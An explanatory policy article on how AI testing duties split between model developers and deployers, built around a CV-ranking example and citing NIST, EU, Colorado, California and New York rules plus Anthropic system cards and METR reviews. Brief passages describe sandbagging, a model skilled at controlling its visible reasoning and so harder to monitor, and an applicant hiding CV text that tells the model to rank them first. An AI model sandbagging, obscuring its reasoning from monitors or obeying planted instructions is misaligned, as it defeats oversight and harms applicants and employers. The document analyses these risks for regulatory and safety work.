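# Splitting AI testing duties between model developers and deployers

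## Who builds, who deploys, and what each can test

One approach to AI regulation splits testing duties between model developers and deployers. The developer, which trains a general AI model, tests whether the model could help someone do severe harm. The deployer, which uses the model for a particular job, tests whether it does that job well enough. Many proposals for AI rules assume roughly this split. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Colorado's AI legislation and the European Union's AI Act all distribute duties among the companies involved, but none of them states the split so simply, and they use the same terms for different companies.

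### A hiring example

Suppose a model developer trains a foundation model, a large AI model that learns from broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. A software company, the application builder, pays for access to the model and uses it to make a product that ranks job applicants using their CVs and the job description. An employer buys the product, and its recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI in its own work. The value chain is the whole sequence from model developer to application builder to deployer.

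Real chains are often longer, with cloud companies, model-hosting sites and app stores somewhere along them. Three actors are enough to show the difficulty.

### The model and the system

A foundation model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it rank job applicants, the builder adds written instructions (the prompt) about what to look for in a CV, software that extracts the text from applicants' files, perhaps a database of past job descriptions, and a screen where recruiters read the results. The model and these additions together are an AI system.

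According to Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, the law should distinguish general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for foundation models, from AI systems to give companies legal certainty. It doesn't take much to turn a model into a system. In answering a question about AI agents, the European Commission counts an interface as a system component, so an agent will typically be an AI system that contains a model.

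The distinction matters for testing because a test result applies only to the thing tested. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates four things that people tend to confuse: a model's answers to a standard set of test questions, the output of an application built on the model, the work product after a human has reviewed that output, and the eventual consequences. In the hiring case, these are the model's test scores, the ranked list, the recruiters' shortlist, and who gets the job. A recruiter who interviews the applicant ranked fortieth has changed the outcome without changing the system.

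### Two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from a body within NIST, describes how a model developer might run one. Before training, the developer lists threat profiles. Each profile names a malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how that use could lead to harm. Testers then give the model tasks relevant to those profiles. The Institute suggests starting with quick automated tests, then using slower, more precise ones if the early results are worrying or inconclusive. It recommends that developers test during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a larger system.

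Testers are supposed to get the best performance they can out of the model by rewording prompts, adding software tools or training it further, because a determined attacker might do the same. In a related exercise, a group called a red team plays the attacker and tries to get past the model's safeguards.

The Institute sets no universal pass mark. The developer assesses what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has, and judges the risk that remains after safeguards against its own risk tolerance. A high score on the capability tasks indicates greater risk. If the developer cannot manage the risk adequately, the Institute advises it to decide whether to modify or delay the release, for example by strengthening safeguards, allowing more time for measurement, or giving fewer people access.

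None of these tests involves CVs, so a model could pass them all and still be poor at telling good applicants from weak ones.

Domain validation tests whether an AI system performs well enough with the real cases, users and procedures of one setting. Here the employer tests the product as configured for its own vacancies, along with the recruiters who read the ranked list. It might take several hundred applications from past hiring rounds and ask two experienced recruiters to mark, independently and without seeing the ranking, the people worth interviewing. It would then count how many of those people the product had ranked too low for anyone to notice, and compare the counts for different groups of applicants. The employer also needs to count again after recruiters have worked with the list, because they may find some of the applicants it ranked too low, or they may trust the list and miss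 them all.

The employer has to choose the standard, preferably before it sees any results. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, an Ontario law firm is considering an AI research assistant whose memos its lawyers will check. For each type of request, the firm will approve the tool only if, after the lawyers' review, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of seriously defective memos is below 3% and no untraceable citations remain in the test sample. Neither limit is a general legal standard, and the firm must justify both by how much errors would harm it.

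Validation of this kind comes before live use and again after a material change to the model, prompt, data or review procedure. A failure means only that this configuration is not good enough for this job, not that the underlying model is dangerous or that the product would do badly for another employer. The employer could refuse the product or limit it to a simpler task, such as spotting missing certificates.

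The word "validation" can be confusing here because developers and deployers both validate. NIST's *Appendix A* to its AI Risk Management Framework lists model validation as a development task and system validation as a deployment task.

### What each company can observe

The model developer knows what went into training, which safeguards it added, which exact version it tested and how that version responded to each test item. The U.S. AI Safety Institute aims its guidelines mainly at initial developers, partly because they have the most insight into a model's design and baseline capabilities. But the developer does not know which jobs the employer is filling, and may not know that anyone is using its model for hiring.

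The builder knows the prompt, the tools and data connected to the model, and how the product turns the model's output into a ranking. It may be able to compare performance across several customers, but it does not usually see whom each customer interviewed or why.

The employer knows who applied, what the job requires, how its recruiters use the list and how the people it hired turned out. But it learns very little about the applicants whom the ranking kept from an interview, so its ordinary records are a weak guide to the product's worst mistakes.

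Suppose the product ranks people with career breaks near the bottom. The cause might be a pattern the model picked up in training, which only the model developer is well placed to investigate. It might be a line in the prompt about "continuous experience", which the builder could find quickly. Or the ranking might be defensible for some jobs but not others, and the employer is the one who can tell. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, warns that when a system combines many third-party components, it may be difficult to attribute a fault to any one of them.

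Each company therefore depends on information from the others. As Reynolds notes, a deployer needs to know when the model or its safeguards change, and needs enough detail about the configuration to keep using the version it tested. The developer needs reports of failures that its own tests did not cover. Without that exchange, an employer could validate the product in March and be using a materially different one by June.

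### One company, several names

One company can hold all three roles. For example, a model developer might sell its own CV-screening product and use it to hire its own staff. That would remove some barriers to information, but testing whether the model helps with weapons would still not test how the product ranks applicants.

The more common source of confusion is vocabulary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses "developer" chiefly for the company that trains the foundation model. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a developer was anyone doing business in the state who developed or substantially modified an AI system, so the obvious developer in the hiring example was the CV-software company. Colorado's governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. Its definition of "developer" also includes some companies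 that make components. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The EU AI Act's definitions, available online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, use "provider" for both the company that supplies the model and the company that supplies the system.

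NIST mostly avoids the problem by describing tasks instead of fixed roles, and one organisation can perform several of them.

| In the hiring example | NIST | Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Performs "AI development" tasks | No separate term; a "developer" only if its model itself counts as an AI system | "Developer" if it intended or marketed the model for such products; not if a builder used the model without its actual knowledge | "Provider" of a general-purpose AI model |
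| CV-software company | Performs development and deployment tasks | "Developer" | "Developer" | "Provider" of an AI system, also called a "downstream provider" |
| Employer | Performs "AI deployment" and "operation and monitoring" tasks | "Deployer" | "Deployer" | "Deployer" |
| Name for the product | AI system | "High-risk artificial intelligence system" | "Covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology) | "AI system" |

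The scope of "deployer" varies among the definitions in the table. An employer that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements is a deployer under the EU definition, which covers any use of an AI system outside private life. It is not a deployer under either Colorado law, because both limit the term to users of tools that bear on consequential decisions such as hiring. The term "deployment" is even less consistent. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, it often means the model developer's own release of the model, so a "pre-deployment" test may end long before the employer hears of the product.

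The labels also change when one company combines roles. Suppose the employer drops the CV-software company, writes its own prompt and connects directly to the foundation model, only for its own hiring. Under the EU definitions it becomes a provider as well as a deployer, because providers include companies that build a system and put it into service under their own name for their own use. Under Colorado's 2026 law it is only a deployer, because the legislature excluded tools built for internal purposes that no one else receives. Under Colorado's 2024 act it would have been both a developer and a deployer, but would not have had to write documentation for other deployers.

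Changing a product can have a similar effect. If the employer retrained the CV product on records of its past hires and kept using it to rank applicants, the 2024 act would have made the employer a developer when the change created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The 2026 definition of a substantial modification depends instead on a material change in the product's use, and the employer would still be using it to rank applicants. In the EU, the answer depends on whether the original provider had planned for the change and, if not, whether it affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

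### Do two partial tests add up?

Reynolds argues that the developer's test and the deployer's test can both be sound and still miss a serious failure. In one constructed example, a model answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product with a search tool. Both findings are true, but the search tool misses a controlling court decision on 20% of requests. Nothing in the remaining citations reveals the gap, so a fifth of the finished memos are defective. Neither study detected this because the first did not test searching and the second counted fabricated citations but not missing ones.

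Reynolds proposes comparing studies on five points before combining them: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. A dangerous-capability evaluation and an employer's validation of a CV product will usually differ on all five. These differences are not flaws, since the two studies address different questions, but they mean that neither result can fill a gap in the other.

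Some risks can escape both the developer's tests and the employer's. The builder might train the model further on old CVs and unintentionally weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. The developer tested the model before that change, and the employer is checking rankings, so both could miss the weakened safeguard. An applicant might also hide text in a CV telling the model to rank that applicant first. NIST describes this type of attack, known as indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will take in. A test for help with weapons would not reveal this weakness, and a validation on last year's honest applications probably would not either.

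When developers and deployers split testing, each runs a partial test with different information. Even if both tests are competent, someone still has to show that together they provide adequate evidence that the system is safe and good enough to use. Where they cannot, someone has to be responsible for what neither test covers.

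## Why divide the testing, and on what principle

Dividing the testing is more complicated than making one company responsible for all of it, but neither the developer nor the deployer is equipped to run every test. The developer would have to predict how its model behaves in products it has never seen. If deployers did all the testing, thousands of them would each have to test whether the same model helps people make weapons, without the access or experts to do it.

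*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to a change in how companies build AI. An older hiring tool learned one task from records with known outcomes. Its developer could hold back some of those records, run the tool on them and count the errors, and another tester with the same records would get the same count. The developer also usually knew what the customer wanted the tool for. A foundation model has no single task, so it is not obvious what to measure. Testers fall back on general abilities such as reasoning, but the scores are a weak guide to how well the model ranks CVs, partly because changing the prompt can greatly alter its behaviour.

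That is a good reason to test again at the point of use, but it doesn't settle who should run which test.

### Control, information and cost

One answer is to divide testing according to who controls each component. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers and places liability for a failure on whoever controls the layer that failed. A company is not liable for layers it cannot control merely because it owns the finished product. Applied to testing, this means that whoever can change a component should test it.

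Another answer is to give the test to whoever knows most about the risk. But as the hiring example showed, no one company knows everything about it. A company that knows how a model will be used may also lack the skill to test it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the companies that adapt a model to a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer.

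Economists who study accidents tend to look at cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows Steven Shavell's work on accident law in holding that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Shavell also argues that where several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to try.

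In the hiring example, these principles can point to three different companies for the same fault. Suppose the model learned in training to rank people with career breaks low. Control points to the model developer, which controls the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Information points to the employer, which knows which of its jobs a career break matters for. But the CV-software company could probably prevent most of the harm for the least money. It could run pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap and, if the scores differed, remove employment dates before the model reads the text. The product would lose some information about experience, but a single fix would protect every customer.

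Control is a better basis for assigning blame after a failure than for assigning tests in advance, because it requires knowing which layer is at fault. Even after a failure, that may be impossible to tell. Under the component parts doctrine in US product liability law, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier is substantially involved in fitting it. The doctrine works only if a court can distinguish the part from the product, which may be impossible once a builder has trained a foundation model further on its own data.

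Dividing duties solely by what each company knows has a different weakness, because a company can avoid acquiring information. A developer that never asks what its customers do with the model would have fewer duties than one that asks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that current law often fails to place liability where prevention is cheapest. The human supervisor who approves the last step can be liable for an error, while the designer of the search or memory component that caused it is not. In the hiring example, the recruiter who signed off the shortlist would be liable for a fault in the software.

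### The Berkeley rule

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, offer voluntary guidance, chiefly for developers of the largest models, in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Their rule for allocating risk-assessment tasks combines information with the ability to act. Under their rule, a company should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or the opportunity to develop that capability. It should also take on the task if it has substantially more of these than others in the value chain.

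Ignorance is a poor excuse under this wording, which covers access that companies "reasonably believe they might have" and applies equally to companies that have the necessary skill and those that could build it.

Barrett and colleagues give examples of how to divide the duties. Model developers should run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, including tests for dangerous capabilities. They should also identify foreseeable misuse and give downstream companies and independent auditors the information they need. Builders and deployers should define the context of use, manage its specific risks, ask the developer for more information when they need it, and report serious vulnerabilities and near misses upstream.

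This is close to the simple split between dangerous capabilities and performance in use, except for builders that train a model further. They should consider also following the developer's guidance, because the altered model often has capabilities the original lacked.

The rule can also give one task to several companies. Both the employer and the CV-software company have enough information to check for the career-break problem, so under the rule both should check. This gives some protection if one of the tests is bad, but the rule provides no way to choose between the companies if they would rather not pay for the same work twice. It also doesn't account for cost. An employer with years of applicant records and no statistician has the information but not the skill, and whether it has a real opportunity to develop the skill depends largely on its budget.

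### Is safety a property of the model?

The Berkeley guidance relies on model tests to find dangers. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay mainly about misuse, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such tests can establish much less about safety than people suppose.

Their central example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harm is in the web page behind the link. The model never sees that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

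Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be guaranteed not to help. A model that never stated a falsehood could still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

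They therefore think a red team should find out what new things a model lets attackers do, early enough for others to prepare. It should not test whether the model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They would also prefer third parties to lead the work, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

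The essay makes an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. It also sets aside people's reliance on bad legal or medical advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense for that problem.

None of this means the deployer should take over the developer's tests. On this account, the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of blocked websites, and the companies that run them may have no connection with the model. The most efficient way to prevent a harm can therefore lie outside the value chain, where a rule that divides duties between developers and deployers does not apply.

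*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay by the same pair published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, develops this into a general view of who should control AI. It ranks the levels at which AI could be controlled, from governments down through model developers, application developers and deployers to end users, and usually favours the lowest workable level. Developers and deployers would share the main responsibility for preventing accidents. But model developers could not comply with a law that made them manage the risks of each deployment, because they cannot know all the deployments.

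The 2025 essay also rejects the obvious technical fix of telling the model more about its user. The model might need extensive access to personal data to judge someone's intentions well, and that access would create new opportunities for theft.

The argument is persuasive about emails but less so about weapons, where it depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that information about making pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Finding out whether a particular model helps with those hard parts requires testing it. Even if safety depends on context, a tester can measure a capability before there is any context.

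### What needs checking before release

O'Keefe (2024) answered the first essay with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. The post claims only that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes careful judgement.

Timing strengthens the case for testing the model. When a developer releases a model publicly, any dangerous capability reaches every user at once, possibly before any deployer has begun validation. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model, but it loses these options if it publishes the weights. Barrett and colleagues warn that the developer then cannot in effect shut down the systems that others build with those weights, and that a leak has the same result.

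This is why even writers who prefer to regulate uses allow some rules about models. Wang and colleagues would accept rules triggered by a model's technical features under three conditions: regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They think such rules are most needed where damage would be catastrophic or irreversible, since a remedy afterwards may do little good. They remain doubtful about the tests, though. They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have made developers assess the risk of critical harm before release, on the grounds that testing the model alone ignores the people and organisations that shape the harm.

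In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible, according to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic made the model available only to certain customers so that defenders could prepare before less careful companies had equally capable models.

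The episode partly supports both sides. A model that finds flaws in software cannot determine whether the person asking will repair or exploit them, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Yet the developer identified the danger without waiting for anyone to deploy the model, and only the developer could limit access in response.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders more time if done well. They still oppose broad government restrictions on what companies may release, partly because models with published weights are only months behind the most capable closed ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers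 will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

A pre-release test can prevent only the harms that the release decision it informs can prevent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* considers safety cases, in which a developer states why a system is safe, gives the evidence and lists what remains uncertain. Safety cases can make the decision to release a model more rigorous, including a model with open weights, but they cannot stop a capability from spreading through published research. People therefore disagree less about whether to test powerful models before release than about what a government may do when the result is bad.

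### Who wants the duties where

Companies have a financial stake in which principle is chosen, and their arguments tend to reflect it. In September 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members, commented on the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines, which addressed model developers. SIIA (2024) asked the Institute to extend the guidance to the entire value chain and to avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers".

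SIIA's reasons had some merit. The risk of misuse depends on who uses a model and how, and SIIA's members include deployers as well as developers, so it was not simply passing the work to outsiders. But it also objected to the advice that developers should not widen access until they had adequately managed the misuse risk. It considered this extremely difficult for any developer, and perhaps impossible for one that publishes its weights. SIIA expects less of developers that publish their weights because they lose control of the model, but that loss of control is also the best reason to make them test before they publish.

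Support for wider duties also comes from outside industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, commented on the second draft in March 2025 and welcomed its new recommendations for companies other than model developers. It wanted these in addition to firm expectations of developers. It asked developers to include independent experts in their threat profiles, capability tests and red teams, and to open their models to independent evaluators before deployment, because developers' own employees have a strong interest in the outcome. It also wanted developers to consult the people who would have to use their documentation before writing it.

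In Europe, by contrast, civil society groups and smaller firms warned during the drafting of the EU's AI Act that large developers would push duties onto companies downstream. The worry has some precedent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, and that this can undermine safety when the people responsible lack practical control. It also says that the final Act reduced some imbalances of power, but that large ones remain because model providers generally have more expertise and resources than their customers.

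A developer can shift testing work to a deployer by contract, even without a favourable statute. Wang and colleagues note that the few providers of foundation models have immense market power, so a small CV-software company may have to accept the terms it is offered. Such a contract decides which company pays the other, but it doesn't help an applicant who lost an interview.

### Can each company rely on the other?

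Dividing the work also gives each company an excuse not to test. The CV-software company may assume that the model developer has tested for bias, while the developer assumes that anyone selling a hiring product will do so.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a deliberate form of this problem. In the simplest version of its model, a developer first raises a product's safety to a level β₀, and a builder then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, and each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and the other quantities are set to 1, the developer's profit is ½β₁ − β₀² and the builder's is ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

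Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator makes the builder alone responsible for ensuring a safety level of at least 0.49. Although the product already exceeds that level, the developer can now add nothing, knowing that the builder must make up the difference. Safety falls only slightly, to 0.49, but the builder now pays for all of the safety work, so its profit falls to about 0.005 while the developer's rises to 0.245.

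Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple game there is always some weak requirement that lowers safety when it applies to the developer alone, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of requirements that backfire widens as the developer's share grows. A requirement at or above the unregulated level does not backfire.

Requirements on both companies can do much better. In the same example, a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. A private agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the builder would gain by doing less than it promised.

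The game is a better model of free-riding than of misunderstanding. Its developer knows exactly how the builder will respond, whereas real companies may not know what the other has tested. It also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can increase. A CV-software company might be able to run a bias test that the developer skipped, but it could hardly test whether the model helps with biological weapons. The result therefore applies most directly to tests that either company could run, which are also the ones each is most likely to leave to the other.

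Shared liability is one way to discourage this. Wang and colleagues explain that in product liability, an injured person can hold every company in the chain of sale liable, and the court leaves those companies to sort out who finally pays. No company can then safely ignore a risk on the ground that another should have tested for it. But litigation is long and expensive when nobody can separate one company's contribution from another's.

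A cheaper remedy is to name each test, assign it to a company, and require companies to pass on a record of what they did and did not test. If the developer states in its documents that it never checked how the model treats career breaks, the CV-software company cannot claim to have relied on that check.

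## The developer's part: testing a model for dangerous capabilities

On any list that assigns each test to a company, the model developer is responsible for searching for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own search in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and a card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Together, the two cards show the procedure from choosing a threat to deciding who may use the model.

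### From a threat to a release decision

Anthropic begins with what a malicious person might try to do. In biology and chemistry, it considers two threats and sets a threshold for each. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could do the work of the few experts with the skill to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and admitted some uncertainty about that judgement.

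Both thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, and Anthropic can rewrite them. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous edition. A developer may learn something that justifies a revision, but no outside body has to agree to the change.

Testers then try to get the model's best performance. Refusals would hide some of the model's abilities, so Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Testing can therefore prove that a model has a capability, but a poor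 result doesn't quite prove that the model lacks it.

Some of the scoring is automatic. For CB-2, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design RNA sequences and make predictions about the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Other tests need people. For Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to work on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements, and graders marked their reports. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, quotes the results:

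| Measure, Mythos 5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages); 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

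Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running computations, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, not comparisons with teams that worked without the model. The low feasibility scores are also hard to interpret because the teams reported serious trouble with the product and its tools, which may have caused some of the weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

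A worrying score does not settle the matter either. In a test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to be informative and its targets were simulated people. Those criticisms are fair, but they leave open whether a model already on sale reaches that tier.

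Automatic graders can also exaggerate danger. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), an AI grader counted 40% of 225 attacks on an older Claude model as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the grader had counted and found no usable harmful instructions. The grader had often counted neatly structured refusals as answers. Only one person checked the responses, but three other automatic graders also gave much lower figures, between about 2% and 12%.

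The developer chooses safeguards after judging the danger. Anthropic released the Mythos 5.1 model to the general public under the name Claude Fable 5.1, with classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from the previous version. In cybersecurity, where the model had become more capable, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

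The last step is publication. The September card runs to more than 200 pages, and most of the evaluations in it are Anthropic's own.

### Why a deployer cannot repeat the work

To check the biology result itself, the employer in the hiring example would need specialists who can tell a workable plan from one that only sounds workable, and few employers have them. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so only people with a security clearance could grade answers on that subject properly.

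The employer would also have the wrong version of the model, since asking Fable about weapons would mostly test its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations had this problem with Fable 5 in June 2026. They could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

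Some checks require access to training data or records. If the test questions or close copies were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and only the developer can search that data. Anthropic also searches training records for signs that the model detected it was being graded, which a customer with access only to the finished model cannot do.

Even specialist evaluators depend on the developer for information. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own, but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic had told it and its knowledge of earlier models. An ordinary deployer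 has much less information than METR had.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack.

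Each of these large developers must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

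New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither law sets a pass mark or requires a regulator to approve a release. The developer writes its own framework, follows it and publishes the results, so the laws mainly penalise a company for failing to report, misleading the public or breaking its own rules. EU law goes further by requiring evaluations of models with systemic risk.

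The two state laws barely address the organisations that use a model. In SB 53, "deploy" means the developer making its model available to others. Neither law gives the employer a duty to test the model or a right to the information it would need to do so. The employer can read the developer's published statement of intended uses and restrictions, but that will not show whether the model ranks CVs well. A small software company that retrains a large developer's model would normally fall below the revenue threshold for the main duties.

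Federal law could still displace both acts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which would have overridden a good deal of state law. A draft has no legal force, and Anthropic's September system card still lists SB 53 among the laws its compliance framework covers.

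### How far to rely on the developer's word

These laws depend heavily on what developers say about themselves, so it matters whether the developers' evidence supports their conclusions. METR has examined parts of two Anthropic risk reports. Its reviews cover misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions, and the automation of research. They don't cover weapons, but they test the same kind of reasoning, in which a developer collects evidence about its own model and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

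Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

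This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier review had a similar result. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026), in a review published that May, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because of what people had learned about the model since its release.

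In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, this time for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them.

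In all three reviews, METR accepted the level of risk that Anthropic reported, but found weaknesses in the evidence or doubted a threshold decision. This is some reason to trust the conclusions so far, but a weaker reason to trust the next one, especially since the October review relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and models become more capable with each release. Anthropic also invites this kind of criticism, so its record is little evidence about developers that don't.

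### What changes after the test

The developer tests a particular model in a particular set-up, but other companies then change both. They often start by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, as in the earlier example of old CVs, and can also make the model better at a legitimate task that is also useful to an attacker.

The software around the model can matter just as much. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls what it does next. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on the harness. In their own experiment, a very small model found every planted flaw in a test program when run inside a system of handmade components, but almost none without them.

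A developer could therefore test the small model and correctly find nothing alarming, while somebody else builds a far more capable system around it. Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever controls a system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. In their experiment that is the builder of the harness, and they say current regulation does not clearly cover that role. Such a duty would be useful when applied to a company selling security software, but it would do little about criminals who build their own harness. That is one reason for developers to keep testing the model with strong tools before release.

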